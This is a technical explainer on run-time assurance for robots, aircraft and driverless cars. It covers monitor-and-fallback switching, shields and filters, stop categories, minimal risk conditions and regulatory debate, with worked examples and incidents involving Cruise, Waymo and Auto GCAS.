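Suppose the robot is following a slow cart instead of approaching a wall, and the switch uses the same 1.58 m threshold in both directions. When the gap grows to 1.59 m, the unassured controller resumes and speeds up. The gap falls to 1.57 m, and the fallback brakes again. Control could switch back and forth like this several times a second, which engineers call chattering.

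The usual remedy is a second, larger threshold for returning control. The fallback might take over at 1.58 m but give control back only after the gap has stayed above 2.5 m for two seconds. The thresholds should be far enough apart that sensor noise and ordinary driving do not immediately trigger the fallback again.

Switching controllers can itself also be dangerous. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill of NASA include smoothing the transition between the two controllers' outputs among the designer's tasks. If one controller is steering left and the other starts by steering right, an instant switch at high speed could make a vehicle skid.

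Distance alone does not always justify handing back control. If the fallback took over because the brakes were weaker than the model predicts, the 1.58 m figure is wrong too, and a gap of 2.5 m may not be enough. If it took over because the unassured controller froze, handing back control also requires evidence that the controller is producing commands on time.

### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, presents it as an alternative to establishing the safety of a complex function at design time. ASTM wrote the standard for drones but allows its use in crewed aircraft, where a person may serve as the complex function or the recovery function. One of its worked examples is ground collision avoidance, which takes control of an aircraft about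 to hit the ground.

| Component in F3269 | Task | In a fighter jet with ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft normally, without full assurance | The pilot |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only data that the other components can rely on | Checks of position, orientation and other readings |
| Safety monitor | Detects dangerous behaviour and selects a recovery function | A program that compares the predicted path with a terrain map |
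| Switch | Passes on the selected commands | The link that gives the autopilot control |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | An autopilot that rolls the wings level and pulls up |

Nagarajan and colleagues described the second edition while ASTM was still voting on it. In their account, the complex function may operate only at points, such as combinations of speed and height, where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone can fly at 15 m/s but its recovery function works only up to 12 m/s, the manufacturer must either develop a better recovery function or limit the drone to 12 m/s.

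The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet whatever assurance level a failure of the complex function's task calls for, including the strictest. Run-time assurance therefore saves effort only if the recovery function is much simpler than the function it replaces. When it is, manufacturers can use commercial parts for the complex function, including car components with no aviation paperwork. ASTM also intends the new edition to let them upgrade that function with few changes to the certification.

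An aircraft may have several monitors that recommend different recovery functions at the same time. The draft required the safety monitor to resolve such conflicts so that the switch always receives a single selection, but it did not prescribe a method.

### Ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is installed on US fighter jets. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. According to the US Air Force Reserve Command, the system takes over as soon as the aircraft's predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

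The timing works as it did for the robot. Suppose a jet dives at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, and the delay and the roll together take 1 second. The jet loses 100 m of height in that second. It then pulls 5 g, of which gravity cancels about 1 g, so its path curves upwards with a radius of about 1,020 m. It loses another 137 m before it is level. The system must therefore act at about 240 m above flat ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the measurements.

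Acting much earlier would also cause trouble, because pilots who experience needless recoveries tend to turn the system off. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. If the system can't confirm a reading such as the aircraft's orientation, it does nothing, because pulling in the wrong direction could fly the aircraft into the ground.

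VeriPhy's monitor, by contrast, uses the fallback whenever the result of a check is unknown. That makes sense for its robot, which can nearly always stop safely and whose normal controller may be faulty. The jet's approach also makes sense, because a jet can't stop and its pilot is usually in full control. The jet's system rarely interferes, but it also protects the pilot less, since a failed sensor switches it off when the pilot may need it.

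Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, the highest published F-16 count. The page is undated, and Lockheed Martin helped develop the system. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports 11 F-16s and three incidents with F-22s. The totals depend on what counts as a save. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22s as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite.

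Test and crash records provide evidence that does not depend on such judgements. In tests up to 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground under control in the more than eight years since installation. Such crashes had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The fall to zero is strong evidence that the system works, although changes in training or missions could have contributed. Neither source reports how often the system intervened needlessly.

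The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is being expanded and upgraded, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). In November 2025, the US Navy asked for the software needed to add such a system to its F/A-18E/F and EA-18G jets, as AIAA's *U.S. Navy Installing Automatic Ground Control Avoidance System* (2025) reports. The system those jets had at the time only warned the pilot, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

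### What NASA proved about the architecture

Tests of one aircraft don't show that the architecture works in general. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a general rule for it with the theorem prover PVS, using the same logic as ModelPlex. Let S be the safety property, M the monitor's condition for leaving the unassured controller in charge, and G a condition under which the fallback can take over safely. The monitor checks M at least once every τ seconds. S always holds if engineers can prove three things:

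1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. If the machine is safe and passes the check, then whatever the unassured controller does before the next check, S stays true and the machine ends in a state where M or G holds.
3. From any state where G holds, the fallback keeps S true for as long as it runs.

The second condition addresses timing. It requires that G still hold if M fails at the next check, so the machine is still in a state that the fallback can handle. The proof needs limits on what the unassured controller can do, such as a maximum speed, but no description of how it works, so the controller can be a neural network.

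A fourth condition allows control to return safely by requiring M to hold whenever the fallback stops. It does not rule out chattering, and in one of the paper's examples both controllers change over at the same boundary. Another rule shows that at least one run of the fallback leads back to a state where M holds, but not that every run does.

Slagel and colleagues applied the rules to three drones. In one example, two drones fly straight at each other, and the fallback moves one of them sideways until they are D metres apart. With sideways acceleration A and top speed V for both drones, the fallback takes over when the distance between them is no longer greater than

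D + 2V·(τ + √(2D/A))

If D is 10 m, V is 10 m/s, A is 5 m/s² and the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds, the sideways movement takes 2 seconds and the switching distance is 10 + 20 × 2.5 = 60 m. The 0.5-second gap between checks accounts for 10 of those metres.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't brake to a stop, so in another example the fallback turns the aircraft and flies it back to the centre of a circular area. The warning zone around that area must be as wide as the distance flown between checks plus the full diameter of the turn. With a speed of 28 m/s, a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second and a check every 0.5 seconds, the zone must be 14 + 112 = 126 m wide.

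The remaining example is a drone that must slow down behind another. The printed formula for its switching distance seems to contain an error, because the distance gets smaller when the monitor checks less often. With the warehouse robot's speed and brakes and a check every 0.3 seconds, the formula gives 1.08 m, which is less than the braking distance alone. The theorem prover should have rejected such a rule, so it probably checked a different version.

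The three proofs assume that speeds stay within their limits, position measurements are exact, switching takes no time, and the fallback moves the drone exactly as modelled. None includes wind. Slagel and colleagues state they do not address the many difficulties of deploying the architecture in industry. An engineer could add sensor errors and actuator delays to the distances, as in the robot example, but would then have to prove the three conditions again.

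### Smaller interventions

A full switch to the fallback replaces everything the unassured controller was doing, even if only one command was slightly too fast. Less drastic methods first work out which commands are safe in the current state, meaning the machine can still avoid harm afterwards. They then change the controller's commands as little as possible.

Suppose the warehouse robot is 1 m from the wall and the unassured controller requests 1.5 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a speed v is safe if

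0.3·v + v²/2 ≤ 1

so the highest safe speed is about 1.15 m/s.

| Method | Response to an unsafe command | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The fallback takes over completely | The robot has been braking since 1.58 m |
| Shield | Blocks the action and substitutes an allowed one | If the choices are 1.5 m/s, 0.5 m/s and stop, it blocks the first |
| Filter | Chooses the safe command nearest to the requested one | The robot drives at 1.15 m/s |
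| Plan repair | Changes the planned path before the controller turns it into commands | A planned position moves further from the wall |

Shields suit machines that choose from a short list of actions, because engineers can work out in advance which actions are safe in which states. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes shield synthesis as a way to enforce properties while interfering as little as possible with the original behaviour. De Niza's enforcer, which is closely related, passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with any command from the safe set, not necessarily the nearest.

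In every control cycle, a filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the requested one. As the robot approaches the wall, the filter gradually lowers its speed. The limit is about 0.74 m/s at 0.5 m from the wall and about 0.24 m/s at 0.1 m. This lets the robot get close enough to pick something up, which a full stop beginning at 1.58 m might prevent.

The disadvantage of a filter is that the robot spends more time at the edge of the recoverable set. If the brakes are weaker than assumed, a switch fails only in the rare moments when it has to act, but a filter may rely on the wrong braking figure throughout every approach. A filter also works only while at least one safe command remains. If a person steps in front of the robot and leaves none, the robot still needs a fallback such as full braking.

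### REDriver: repairing the plan

According to Sun and colleagues, earlier enforcement systems for driving software mostly used blunt measures such as emergency braking. REDriver instead changes the planned trajectory, a list of future positions and speeds. It works with Apollo, an open-source driving system, and sits between the planner and the controller that turns the trajectory into steering and braking. Its rules are Chinese traffic laws, written in a language derived from signal temporal logic. One rule requires a car that is within 2 m of the stop line at a red light, and not turning right, to slow to below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds.

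REDriver works in these steps:

1. Combine the plan with Apollo's predictions about other road users and traffic lights to get a trace of the next few seconds.
2. Calculate the trace's robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the rules.
3. If the margin is below a chosen threshold, find the earliest moment when this happens.
4. Calculate how strongly each quantity, such as speed or position, affects the margin at that moment.
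5. Change the most influential quantity that the car controls, and halve the change if it makes the margin worse.

In the paper's example, the stop line is 44 m ahead, and the plan would put the car 0.75 m past it after 8 seconds, when the light is red. With a threshold of 10, the margin first becomes too small at 6 seconds, when the car would be at 35.85 m. REDriver moves that position back by 7.7 m, to 28.15 m, and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

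The repaired plan makes little sense if the car follows all of it. The car would cover 3.3 m between seconds 4 and 6, then 16.6 m in the next two seconds, and still cross the line. The method relies on Apollo continually replacing its plan, so the car follows only the first part of each one. Sun and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and do not model how speed and position depend on each other.

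The tests of REDriver used simulated situations chosen because Apollo often broke the law in them. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which the car obeyed the traffic-light rules.

| Scenario | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Best threshold | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

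REDriver sometimes reacted too late with a threshold of 0. With a threshold of 1.0, it changed between 17% and 52% of plans, compared with less than 8% at 0.9, because many good plans have a margin of exactly 1. Checking and repairing a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12 milliseconds.

The best results are somewhat optimistic because Sun and colleagues found the best threshold on the same scenarios they report results for. In a wider test of 14 rules and parts of rules, REDriver enforced seven, meaning the car complied with each in more than half of the runs. The other seven failed because the simulator lacked features such as fog lights.

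At the first two junctions, Apollo broke the rules by being too cautious and stopping at green lights. REDriver made it drive on, and the average journey through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to about 45 seconds. Making a car drive on requires more trust in its sensors than making it brake, because a car that wrongly detects a green light would be pushed into the junction. REDriver assumes the sensor data are accurate.

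Later work has tested the monitoring part of this approach on real roads. Quansah and Bonnah's 2026 drive tested how fast a monitor can evaluate formulas, but it did not test whether a program can repair plans safely.

REDriver also doesn't prove that the car can follow a repaired plan or that the repair will be sufficient, so it complements a fallback but can't replace one. At the busy T-junction, some of REDriver's repairs had no effect because Apollo issued its own emergency stop command, which takes priority over any planned trajectory.

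## When should the system slow down, stop, yield or carry on?

Stopping is safe for a robot in an empty warehouse aisle, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or a drone 50 m up, so designers have to decide in advance which response fits which deviation. Many designs, including Apollo, give an emergency stop priority over any milder response, on the assumption that a stationary machine is safe.

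The table lists the main responses, starting with those that give up the least of the machine's task.

| Response | Deviation it suits | What it needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and warn | A small breach with plenty of margin, such as 21 km/h on an empty track | Someone who reads the warning and can act on it | After many false alarms, people ignore the real one |
| Slow down | Weak brakes, a slippery surface, shorter sensor range | Brakes that still work in part | Faster vehicles come up from behind |
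| Widen margins | Late or imprecise data | A known relation between the error and the extra distance | Other drivers cut into the gap, or a robot no longer fits through a door |
| Yield | Doubt about what another road user will do | A place to wait and a rule for when to go | Two machines wait for each other indefinitely |
| Replan | A blocked route or an unreachable goal | A current map and time to compute | The new route breaks a different rule |
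| Hand over to a person | A situation that the machine can't handle but a person can | An alert person and several seconds | The person takes over unprepared |
| Pull over | A fault that leaves steering, brakes and sensors usable | Free space, and knowledge of what is around and under the vehicle | The vehicle moves when it should have stayed still |
| Stop at once | Loss of steering or sensing, or a collision | Surroundings in which a stationary machine is safe | Vehicles behind run into it, or it blocks an ambulance |
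| Withdraw the fleet from part of its domain | An error that every vehicle probably shares | A remote command and a way to bring vehicles home | Passengers lose the service, and vehicles may stop in bad places |

A milder response is often enough. Suppose the quarry hauler's brakes have lost half their strength. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the hauler slows from 20 km/h to 14, it can still stop in the distance its model predicted for 20, ignoring the response delay. It could carry on working at that speed, provided the brakes are not still getting worse.

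Slowing down can be dangerous on a motorway. If a car slows to 40 km/h and a truck approaches from behind at 80 km/h, the truck closes a 100 m gap in nine seconds.

### Fewer permitted commands as the gap shrinks

In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of grading to cruise control. The controller has five commands: accelerate, cruise, decelerate, brake and stop. An enforcer between the controller and the car must keep the gap to the car ahead above 10 m. Sarwar and colleagues divide the range of gaps and speeds into four regions, with tighter limits on commands as the danger grows.

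They set the regions from a curve of the highest safe speed at each gap d:

v_safe = √(v_f² + 2 × 6 × (d − 10))

Here v_f is the speed of the car ahead and 6 m/s² is the hardest braking available. With the car ahead at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the limit is 23.5 m/s at a gap of 40 m and 17.7 m/s at 20 m. The same formula results if both cars brake at 6 m/s² at the same instant, so the formula allows no time to respond. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require a larger gap.

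In the simulated test, a faulty controller keeps sending commands to speed up. The enforcer can delay a command, suppress it or insert one of its own.

| Time | Controller's command | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Accelerate | Delays the command until 1.29 s, when the gap reaches 100 m |
| 5.22 s | None | Inserts "cruise", because the gap has fallen below 100 m |
| 9.00 s | Accelerate | Suppresses the command at a gap of 79 m |
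| 10.67 s | None | Inserts "decelerate" at a gap of about 70 m |

The enforcer kept the gap safe and never had to brake hard or stop the car. Without it, the gap eventually fell below 10 m. Two of the four interventions came between the controller's commands, which arrive once a second. An enforcer that could only edit those commands would have made those two interventions up to 0.8 seconds later.

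The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds to respond to each command. That is fast enough for a car, but the figure comes from a single simulated run of about 15 seconds, in which the car ahead never changed speed. Sarwar and colleagues leave tests on physical hardware to future work.

### A weaker promise that the machine can still keep

The enforcer relies on accurate distances. If the network that delivers them slows down, the contract's assumption fails, and an ordinary contract then promises nothing at all. Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, in *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation* (2024), add a third part to the contract that specifies what the machine still owes. They call it the weakening operator, ω. If the environment breaks the assumption by at most d_A, the machine may miss its original guarantee by at most

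d_G = ω(d_A)

An ordinary contract is the special case in which ω becomes infinite as soon as the assumption fails. If ω is zero, the machine must still meet its full guarantee.

Their example is again a cruise control, which assumes that messages about the car ahead take at most 100 milliseconds. It guarantees that the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) stays at 3 seconds or more, and that the gap keeps returning to 20 m or less so that traffic flows well. When the delay rises to 500 milliseconds, the monitor measures a breach of 400 milliseconds. An optimisation program then calculates the smallest increase in the gap limit that still keeps the time to collision at 3 seconds or more, which is 2 m. The car aims for a gap of 22 m until the network recovers, then goes back to 20 m.

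The car allows some loss of traffic flow but still meets its safety requirement. Designers have to specify this choice explicitly because robustness doesn't distinguish between units, so an allowance of 2 on the whole guarantee could also let the time to collision fall by 2 seconds. Kang and colleagues prevent this with a separate constraint that holds the time to collision at 3 seconds.

They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a simpler safety rule that the gap must be at least 5 m. They delayed the distance sensor by 3, 7, 10 and 12 readings and ran each case once with adaptation and once without. The car without adaptation had one collision and one near-collision, and the car with adaptation had neither. (The text puts the collision at a delay of 7 readings, but a graph appears to mark it at 10.)

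The optimisation took about 80 milliseconds on average, but the time varied widely. It failed to find a solution more often as the delay grew, so the protection was least reliable when the data were oldest. When it failed, the car went back to its original gap. Slowing down would be a better default, because returning to the original gap means driving as if there were no delay.

### When safe commands ruin the mission

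A machine can also avoid every collision and still fail to complete its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulates vehicles that must pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal on a limited fuel budget. A faulty planner might skip a checkpoint or take a detour that uses too much fuel, and a monitor that checks only for collisions would not detect either fault.

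Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts several steps ahead for each command. It rejects the command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. The fallback then keeps the vehicle in its lane at a lower speed. They compared this with other methods over 108 simulated runs per method, all with deliberately faulty commands.

| Method | Mission success | Detection rate for infeasible missions | Fallbacks per run |
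|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplex switch for driving safety | 0.44 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 0.44 | 0.41 | 30.3 |
| Predictive mission monitor | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked the current state detected many of the failures and intervened about 30 times per run, but missions succeeded no more often than with no monitor. By the time it detected a problem, the vehicle often could no longer recover. Looking ahead roughly halved entries into restricted areas and required far fewer interventions, but about a quarter of the missions still failed.

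How much a deviation affects safety depends on the mission. A parcel van that misses a stop annoys customers, but a drone that uses up the battery it needs to fly home may fall on someone.

### Handing over to a person

A car at 100 km/h travels 278 m in 10 seconds. If a person needs that long to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, the car must drive itself safely for the whole distance. Handover therefore suits problems the car can predict, such as the approaching end of its operational design domain, but not a sudden loss of sensors.

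The UN rules adopted in June 2026 distinguish driving features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over, from features that do not. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter handover rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the car would warn the person with a light and with sound or vibration, and strengthen the warning if the person did not respond. It would reduce its control gradually as the person took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe. If there were too little time for a handover, the car would have to stop.

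The last proposal closes a gap in the chain of responses. Handing over control of a car with two seconds to spare doesn't make anyone safer.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines them in IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What happens | Effect on a robot arm |
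|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off immediately | Mechanical brakes clamp the joints, and the arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | The arm slows down along its path before the brakes hold it |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The motors hold the arm in position, ready to continue |

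An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that a faulty controller can't start the machine again. Category 0 depends on the least equipment and works even if the controller has failed completely. Category 1 is gentler but needs working motors and control for the fraction of a second that braking takes. Category 2 suits short interruptions, such as a person walking past, and needs a monitor to check that the machine is standing still.

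Cutting the power immediately (a category 0 stop) is safe only if the machine is stable without it. A drone would fall, so SAFEGUARD calculates where it would land. A two-legged robot would topple over, and a gripper that holds its load with an electromagnet would drop it.

Any controlled stop also needs room. The planner in *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) accepts a robot's movement only if it can produce a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check. The certificate must show that the robot's whole body clears every obstacle, that the robot can brake safely along the way, and that every place it might come to rest lies inside the goal.

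Suppose the goal allows an error of 5 cm, and braking and steering errors can leave the robot up to 3 cm from where it planned to stop. The planned stopping point must be within 5 − 3 = 2 cm of the goal's centre, so a plan that ends 4 cm away fails. The planner can try moving the stopping point 2 cm towards the centre, but it must then check the whole movement again, because the change may bring a corner of the robot too close to a wall.

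With a 5 cm tolerance and 15 seconds to plan, the method certified 61 of 139 tasks based on building floor plans, compared with 44 for a simpler version. Another planner found routes for 119 of the tasks but obtained certificates for only 13, so most of its routes came without proof that the robot could stop where it should.

A task without a certificate is unresolved and may be safe, but the robot still has to do something. Zheng and colleagues note that withholding a new command is safe only if the robot can already make a valid stop from its current state. They also count an emergency stop before the goal as a safe abort, not an arrival. For example, a hospital robot that stops halfway down a corridor has met its safety requirement, but someone still has to move it.

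### Where may a driverless car stop?

For cars, the usual final response is to reach a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the definition from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE, as a condition to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not complete its trip. The vehicle reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which Highways News' *CCAV and BSI issue new guidance on safe stopping of automated vehicles* describes as slowing down and steering to a stop in as safe a location as possible.

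The 2026 UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185, use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". They specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal to the UN body responsible for the rules, adds that the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop, for example, in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway, or in the nearest parking spot.

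These places differ greatly in their risks and in the abilities a car needs to reach them. Almost any car with working brakes can stop in its lane, but other vehicles may hit it there. To reach a parking spot, a car may need to see, steer and plan for several more minutes, which it can't do if its sensors have just failed.

Under China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, a car whose fallback user fails to take over should aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, the car should at least stop in its lane. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

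### The dispute over unsafe stopping places

UN experts have not agreed on what follows if a car stops successfully in a bad place. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), submitted in April, SAE objected to draft wording that would let features without a fallback user meet a lower standard. It wanted features with and without a fallback user to aim for a safe location, in line with traffic rules, after leaving their operational design domain.

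On the same day, SAE proposed a narrower reading of the duty to report failed stops. Under this reading, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the regulation does not require a report if a car reaches the mitigated risk condition in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define, or if conflicts with other road users occur on the way. The two proposals are compatible. Under both, a car should aim to stop in a safe place, but its maker would not have to report under this heading if it stopped somewhere unsafe.

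GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July the experts dropped the passages about the choice of stopping place from the guidance on failures. They instead added a test of whether the car reached a safe state in the way the manufacturer had described in its safety case. They left for later cases where the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the car moved on.

SAE has a point, since manufacturers can't report consistently on an undefined term. But the July test leaves much to the manufacturer. If a safety case allows a stop in the lane, a car that stops just beyond a blind bend apparently passes the test.

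An unsafe place can be defined in terms that a monitor could check. Suppose drivers come round the bend at 25 m/s, see the stationary car from 60 m away, take 1 second to respond and brake at 6 m/s². They need

25 × 1 + 25²/(2 × 6) = 77 m

and so hit the car. A rule could require a car to keep moving slowly, if it still can, until approaching drivers have enough distance to stop.

The argument continued in September, when Canada proposed replacing "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and requiring the car to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. The United Kingdom listed open questions about the definition, the assessment of risk and what a car must do after it has stopped. The guidance is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

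### Cruise, October 2023: the car that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 m at up to about 12 km/h.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024 together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. They found that the car had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Its software was designed to pull over after such an impact. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software was not tracking her by then.

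Clearing the lane after a light bump is reasonable only if nobody is under or against the car, and the car moved off without establishing that. Staying put after a minor bump blocks traffic for some minutes, while driving off with a person underneath may kill them. A car that can't tell which kind of collision it has had should therefore stay where it is until a person has checked.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated it to make them stay stationary after a collision like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

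The Cruise case also shows why the UN dispute matters. The harm happened during the car's manoeuvre, but the car came to rest at the end. Under SAE's reading, the manoeuvre would therefore not be a reportable failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, although the collision itself would fall under the separate rules for monitoring vehicles in service.

### Waymo, December 2025: too many cars asking for help

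Waymo's cars caused trouble in the same city by waiting. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that requests piled up. Some cars stood still waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion.

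If the fleet sends 30 requests a minute and staff can answer 20, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are unanswered and a new one waits 15 minutes for an answer.

The cars had detected the dark signals correctly, and asking for confirmation is a cautious response for a single car. It failed because the power cut affected the whole fleet at once. Testing each car separately will not reveal this problem, so the contract's assumptions should include the capacity of the remote staff and a rule for what the car should do if nobody answers.

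Waymo suspended its service during the power cut and sent its cars instructions to pull over and park until they could return to their depots. It then announced that it would send cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it would revise its confirmation procedure and emergency plans. Regulators are looking at the same weakness. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested that the UN group might develop requirements for cars that do not receive expected remote support.

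### Waymo, November 2026: off the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to drive on city streets.

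Here the cars carried on when they should have yielded or replanned. A closure changes which roads a car may use, even if the lane ahead looks empty, so a monitor that checks only distances would miss the violation. The patrol cars also served as an instruction. Draft UN guidance from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for strategies to detect and respond to instructions from police and other road-safety agents. Its examples include giving way, avoiding a certain road and not overtaking, which officers may signal with lights, sirens or written signs.

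Withdrawing the fleet was the right response to an error that several cars had made, because any other car with the same software might make it too. It also kept cars off the freeway, where a car that detects its mistake only after entering a closed stretch has few good places to stop and may be among construction workers or facing fast traffic.

While Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, it loses journeys that they would have completed safely, and passengers who still travel by Waymo spend longer on city streets, among pedestrians and cyclists. Before the cars return to freeways, Waymo needs evidence that they recognise closures and obey officers. Hours of uneventful freeway driving would not provide that evidence, because a car can drive for a long time without meeting a closure or an officer.

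## Can contracts constrain robots run by neural networks and language models?

A monitor and a fallback work the same way with any controller, but engineers know much less about a learned controller than about one they wrote themselves. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers set during training, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers what it will do, for example, on a wet road at dusk.

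Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, manufacturers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else, so testers look for code that they cannot trace to a requirement. Cofer (2020) points out in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this check does not work for a learned component, because engineers cannot trace any of its code to a requirement. The inputs are also hard to specify. An engineer can write down the range of a speed sensor, but not the set of all possible camera images of a taxiway.

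Cofer surrounds the network with monitors rather than trying to explain it. In the demonstration, a network uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. Conventional programs estimate the same distance from GPS, edges in the image and inertial sensors, and the system relies on the estimate with the highest confidence. If the aircraft is drifting too far, the system orders it to slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Cofer deliberately trained a network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The demonstration covers individual runs and does not include failure rates.

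*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions but controls the machine only while the monitor allows it.

### A monitor around a neural network that drives

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used ModelPlex monitors to check the commands of a neural network that drives a simulated car on a single-lane highway. The network can make the car brake, hold its speed or accelerate. They proved a two-car model safe and derived the condition that each command must meet. Like the formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the condition compares where the two cars would stop.

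Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the monitor checks once a second. The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², and the network's car can brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Command | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brake | 25 m |
| Hold speed | 45 m |
| Accelerate | 56.5 m |

At a gap of 50 m, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If the network outputs the command to accelerate, a monitor with a fallback makes the car brake. A shield instead uses the network's scores for all three commands to select the highest-scoring one that meets the shield's condition, which could be to hold speed.

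Prebet and colleagues trained the network in highway-env, a driving simulator in which other cars rarely brake hard. They then ran 1,000 tests in which the car ahead made an emergency stop. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of them. With either the monitor or the shield added, it never crashed, although neither uses information about how the network works.

Every test began in a state where braking could still prevent a crash. The simulator also differed from the specification used in the proof. By default, its "brake" command only lowers the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues switched to direct braking and acceleration, but other differences remained.

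These differences mattered because the shield normally works only while a second monitor confirms that the surroundings behave as modelled. In the simulator, that check would have disabled the shield most of the time, so the researchers relaxed it to test only whether the car was still in a state that the proof covers. The relaxed check has the same weakness as watching only the water tank's level, because brakes weaker than the model assumes could go unnoticed until the car leaves the safe states.

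Engineers can also check a network against the condition before release. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes a search for any state in which the network's command would break the condition. If no such state exists, the network is safe without a monitor on its commands, as long as the model matches the real system.

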